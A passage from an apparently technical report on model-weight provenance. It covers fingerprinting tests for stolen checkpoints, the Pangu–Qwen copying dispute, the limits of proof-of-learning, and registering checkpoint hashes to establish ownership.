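The evidence from weights is by far the strongest. In the second row, the researchers replaced all the model's embeddings with zeros and trained new ones. The match was not significant after 1.6 billion tokens but was overwhelming by 3.3 billion, because training with the inherited layers had moved the new embeddings into the old arrangement. Evidence from training order fades faster, and the longer OLMo run gave a weaker result even with four times as many query tokens.

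The evidence for marks barely applies to stolen checkpoints. The fine-tuning run used about one 50,000th of the 62 billion tokens between two saves in the earlier inventory, and Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal. Even the longest run in the table is short compared with the training that would follow some thefts. Someone who took a 15-trillion-token run at 60 per cent and completed it would train on another 6 trillion tokens.

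### Pangu and Qwen

A July 2025 dispute showed how hard it can be to settle such a case in public. Huawei released its mixture-of-experts model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so HonestAGI was alleging undisclosed copying, not a break-in.

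*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple measure, the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices, calculated for every layer. This gave four curves from the first layer to the last, which the group rescaled and compared between models. Between Pangu and Qwen, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also found closely matching curves in known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made from a smaller Qwen.

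Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using open-source code but said it had followed the licences. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that a former employee also claimed Pangu had reused elements of Qwen.

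The method was 99.6 per cent accurate on a benchmark of known relationships, but it has real weaknesses. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so a high correlation is less surprising than it would be with independent points. Correlations between pairs of models in the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so it is hard to infer a particular relationship from a correlation. Zhang and Goldstein point out that the method gives a similarity score, not a true p-value.

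*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) argues that a correlation is unpersuasive without the scores of unrelated models for comparison. The group had taken its analysis off GitHub, and no neutral party reran the numbers during the dispute. Zhang and Goldstein later listed Pangu as a model of unclear origin. The published evidence justified a serious investigation, but it did not establish that Huawei had copied Qwen, and certainly did not support the group's further claim that Huawei's staff probably knew of misconduct.

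Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool mainly to avoid false accusations. It combines several kinds of evidence and reports uncertain cases as unresolved. It produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between models from different families, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. A developer accusing a competitor of theft would need stronger evidence, such as results from the exact tests.

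### Who owns a sequence of checkpoints

Comparing two models' weights can show that they share an origin, but not which came first. Zhu and colleagues' test can't distinguish a model's parent from another descendant of the same ancestor. An owner would normally show that their model came first by producing earlier checkpoints, but a thief who had copied those checkpoints could produce them too.

This undermines proof-of-learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer keeps a sequence of checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and accepts the result if it is close enough to the next:

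distance(repeated result, next checkpoint) ≤ tolerance

The tolerance allows for small differences between repeated runs. Jia and colleagues reasoned that an honest trainer would already have this record, whereas forging one should take at least as much work as training the model. But a thief who took the checkpoints, data and logs would have the genuine record. Later research, some of it by the scheme's inventors, also showed that forgers could pass the check with less work than honest training takes, so a valid-looking proof isn't decisive even when nothing has been stolen.

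Registering evidence in advance would help more. A developer can compute a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and register it with an independent timestamping service. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. At 32 bytes each, hashes for all 5,760 saves in the earlier inventory would take up less than 200 kilobytes. A timestamp proves only that someone had the file by that date, and a thief could register a stolen file. But if the owner registers every save as the cluster writes it, starting with the random initial weights, any timestamp the thief gets for the same file will be later.

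The developer should also register its training order and the secret patterns of its marks. Otherwise, a dishonest accuser could study a rival's model and then invent an order or pattern to fit it. The order test's p-values are valid only if the order was random and the accuser did not choose it afterwards.

Registration works only if the owner keeps some of the files, because nobody can check a hash against a deleted checkpoint. This is another reason to keep a few full checkpoints offline. For the other checkpoints, the owner could keep the kind of fingerprint Bin Adil and Aamir describe, which contains small samples of the weights and takes up about 1.5 megabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

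The owner's archive of checkpoints could also help date the theft. Suppose the thief's training moved the weights 5 units from the stolen checkpoint, in a direction unrelated to the owner's later training. The stolen checkpoint would be 5 units from the suspect model, while a checkpoint 3 units further along the original run would be √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8, units away. The nearest checkpoint would therefore indicate roughly when the theft occurred. The estimate would be less precise if both runs had changed the weights in similar ways after the theft.

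If the thief had merged several checkpoints, the owner might be able to identify them. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated the proportions of three models in one merged model as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Checkpoints from a single run would be harder to separate, because they differ from one another in similar ways.

### What recognition can achieve

A match could support a lawsuit or help a government justify sanctions. Brown and colleagues add that learning when and where a copy leaked helps a developer fix the weakness. The date of the theft also matters for damages, because a checkpoint stolen later in training saves the thief more computation.

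A statistical match between two models can't show how the weights left the developer. A model built under licence would match as closely as one built from a stolen checkpoint, so a court would also need contracts, access logs or witnesses. The court might have to order the suspect company to hand over its weights, and the developer would probably want a neutral expert to compare the two sets without giving either company the other's files.

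Even a successful case would not recover the model, because the thief could keep copies anywhere. Every test also needs the suspect model's weights, access to the running model or a sample of its text. An intelligence service that used a stolen model only on its own closed network might never expose any of these.
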